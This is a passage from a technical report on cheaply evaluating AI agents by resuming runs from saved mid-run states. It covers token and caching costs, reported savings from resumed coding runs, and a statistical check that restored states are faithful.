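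Storage is a smaller problem for evaluators than for developers who train agents. Liu and colleagues rejected snapshots that include memory because their system saves a state after every turn, and storing memory each time would take too much space. Evaluators need only one snapshot per milestone if they can detect the milestone during the run. If a person judges the run afterwards, evaluators need a snapshot of every turn where the milestone might have occurred.

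### What long transcripts cost

A replayed start gives the agent a long transcript, which the model normally rereads in full at every turn. If a trial starts with 100,000 tokens of context and lasts 40 turns, the model reads at least 4 million input tokens, or about 4.8 million if each turn adds 1,000 tokens. With the same growth over 40 turns, a prepared start with a 5,000-token transcript would need about 1 million.

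Caching reduces this cost because the provider stores the processed form of text that the model has already read and charges less when the same text appears again. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, reading the initial 100,000 tokens 40 times costs as much as reading 490,000 tokens at full price. Trials from the same prefix can share a cache if evaluators run them before it expires.

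Running 100 trials of 4.8 million tokens each would cost about $400 at AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens. The actual cost would depend on how many tokens were read from the cache and how many the model generated, but it would still be small compared with the cost of collecting the prefixes at AISI's price for full runs.

### How much resuming saves

Ding and Zhang measured the savings from resuming coding runs midway. On SWE-bench Verified, they made ten attempts at each problem. The first started from scratch, and each of the others had a 50% chance of resuming from the middle of an earlier attempt. In the best case, with Gemini 3 Pro, the average cost per problem fell from $2.88 to $2.38, or 17.4%, and the agent solved about the same share of problems. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, with five attempts per problem and a smaller model, the average cost fell from $1.29 to $1.25, or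 3.1%.

An average of 4.5 of the ten attempts resume, so the 17.4% saving works out to about 39% per resumed attempt if the fresh ones cost the same as before. The published costs assume that the provider caches all earlier text. Without caching, resuming would save less, because the provider would charge full price for the model to read each inherited transcript.

Liu and colleagues report a larger saving, with their system using 32–52% as many tokens as four independent attempts. But it resumes only after a first attempt has failed, and it stops when one continuation succeeds. Both systems choose their restart points, and Ding and Zhang also discard attempts that broke existing tests. Evaluators who want an unbiased stage rate can't do any of this, so they can't use either figure to predict their own savings.

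### The labour of prepared starts

Prepared starts replace most of these computing costs with labour. If an evaluator paid $800 a day took three days to build and test a starting state for each of three later stages, the states would cost $7,200. By comparison, 714 runs would cost about $60,700 at $85 each, or about $850 at $1.19 each.

Replay compares less favourably when evaluators test several models, because they can reuse a prepared state for every model but need a separate replayed pool for each. They may need a new pool even for an updated version of the same model, since the update could change how it reaches the milestone. Replay also requires someone to build the system that saves and restores the states.

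### A check to run first

Before collecting a large pool, evaluators can test their restoration method on a few prefixes. In the cheapest test, which does not use the model, they restore a prefix on a spare copy of the machine, run the next few recorded actions, and compare the results with those in the transcript. This often reveals a missing package, an expired login or a program that has stopped. Dokme and colleagues accept a state into their benchmark only if it restores exactly when they replay the original run, and their software verifies each new copy before the model acts.

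A restored machine can still fail when the agent does something the original run never did. Evaluators should therefore let the agent continue from some of the prefixes and compare its pass rate with that of the original runs from the same milestone. If the restoration is faithful, the two rates have the same expected value, because both are averages over the same prefixes. For a fair comparison, evaluators must choose prefixes without regard to what happened later, restore the original budgets, and report any prefix they could not restore.

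Suppose 100 runs reached a milestone and 50 of them passed the next stage. The evaluators restore all 100 prefixes and continue each one once. If 48 pass, there is no sign of a problem, but if only 30 pass, the restoration has probably damaged some of the states. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates is at most about 14 percentage points, so the check would almost always detect a method that makes half of the states useless but would probably miss one that ruins a tenth of them.

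The check works poorly at a stage that agents rarely pass. If the original pass rate is 14%, even a method that ruins half the states lowers it by only seven points. Evaluators should choose an easier milestone for the check, or an easier version of the task that uses the same machines and services. They can also repeat the check with prefixes that are a few weeks old, to see whether logins have expired or websites have changed.

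A restored pass rate well above the original also needs an explanation. The restoration may have removed damage the agent had caused, or given back messages it had already used.
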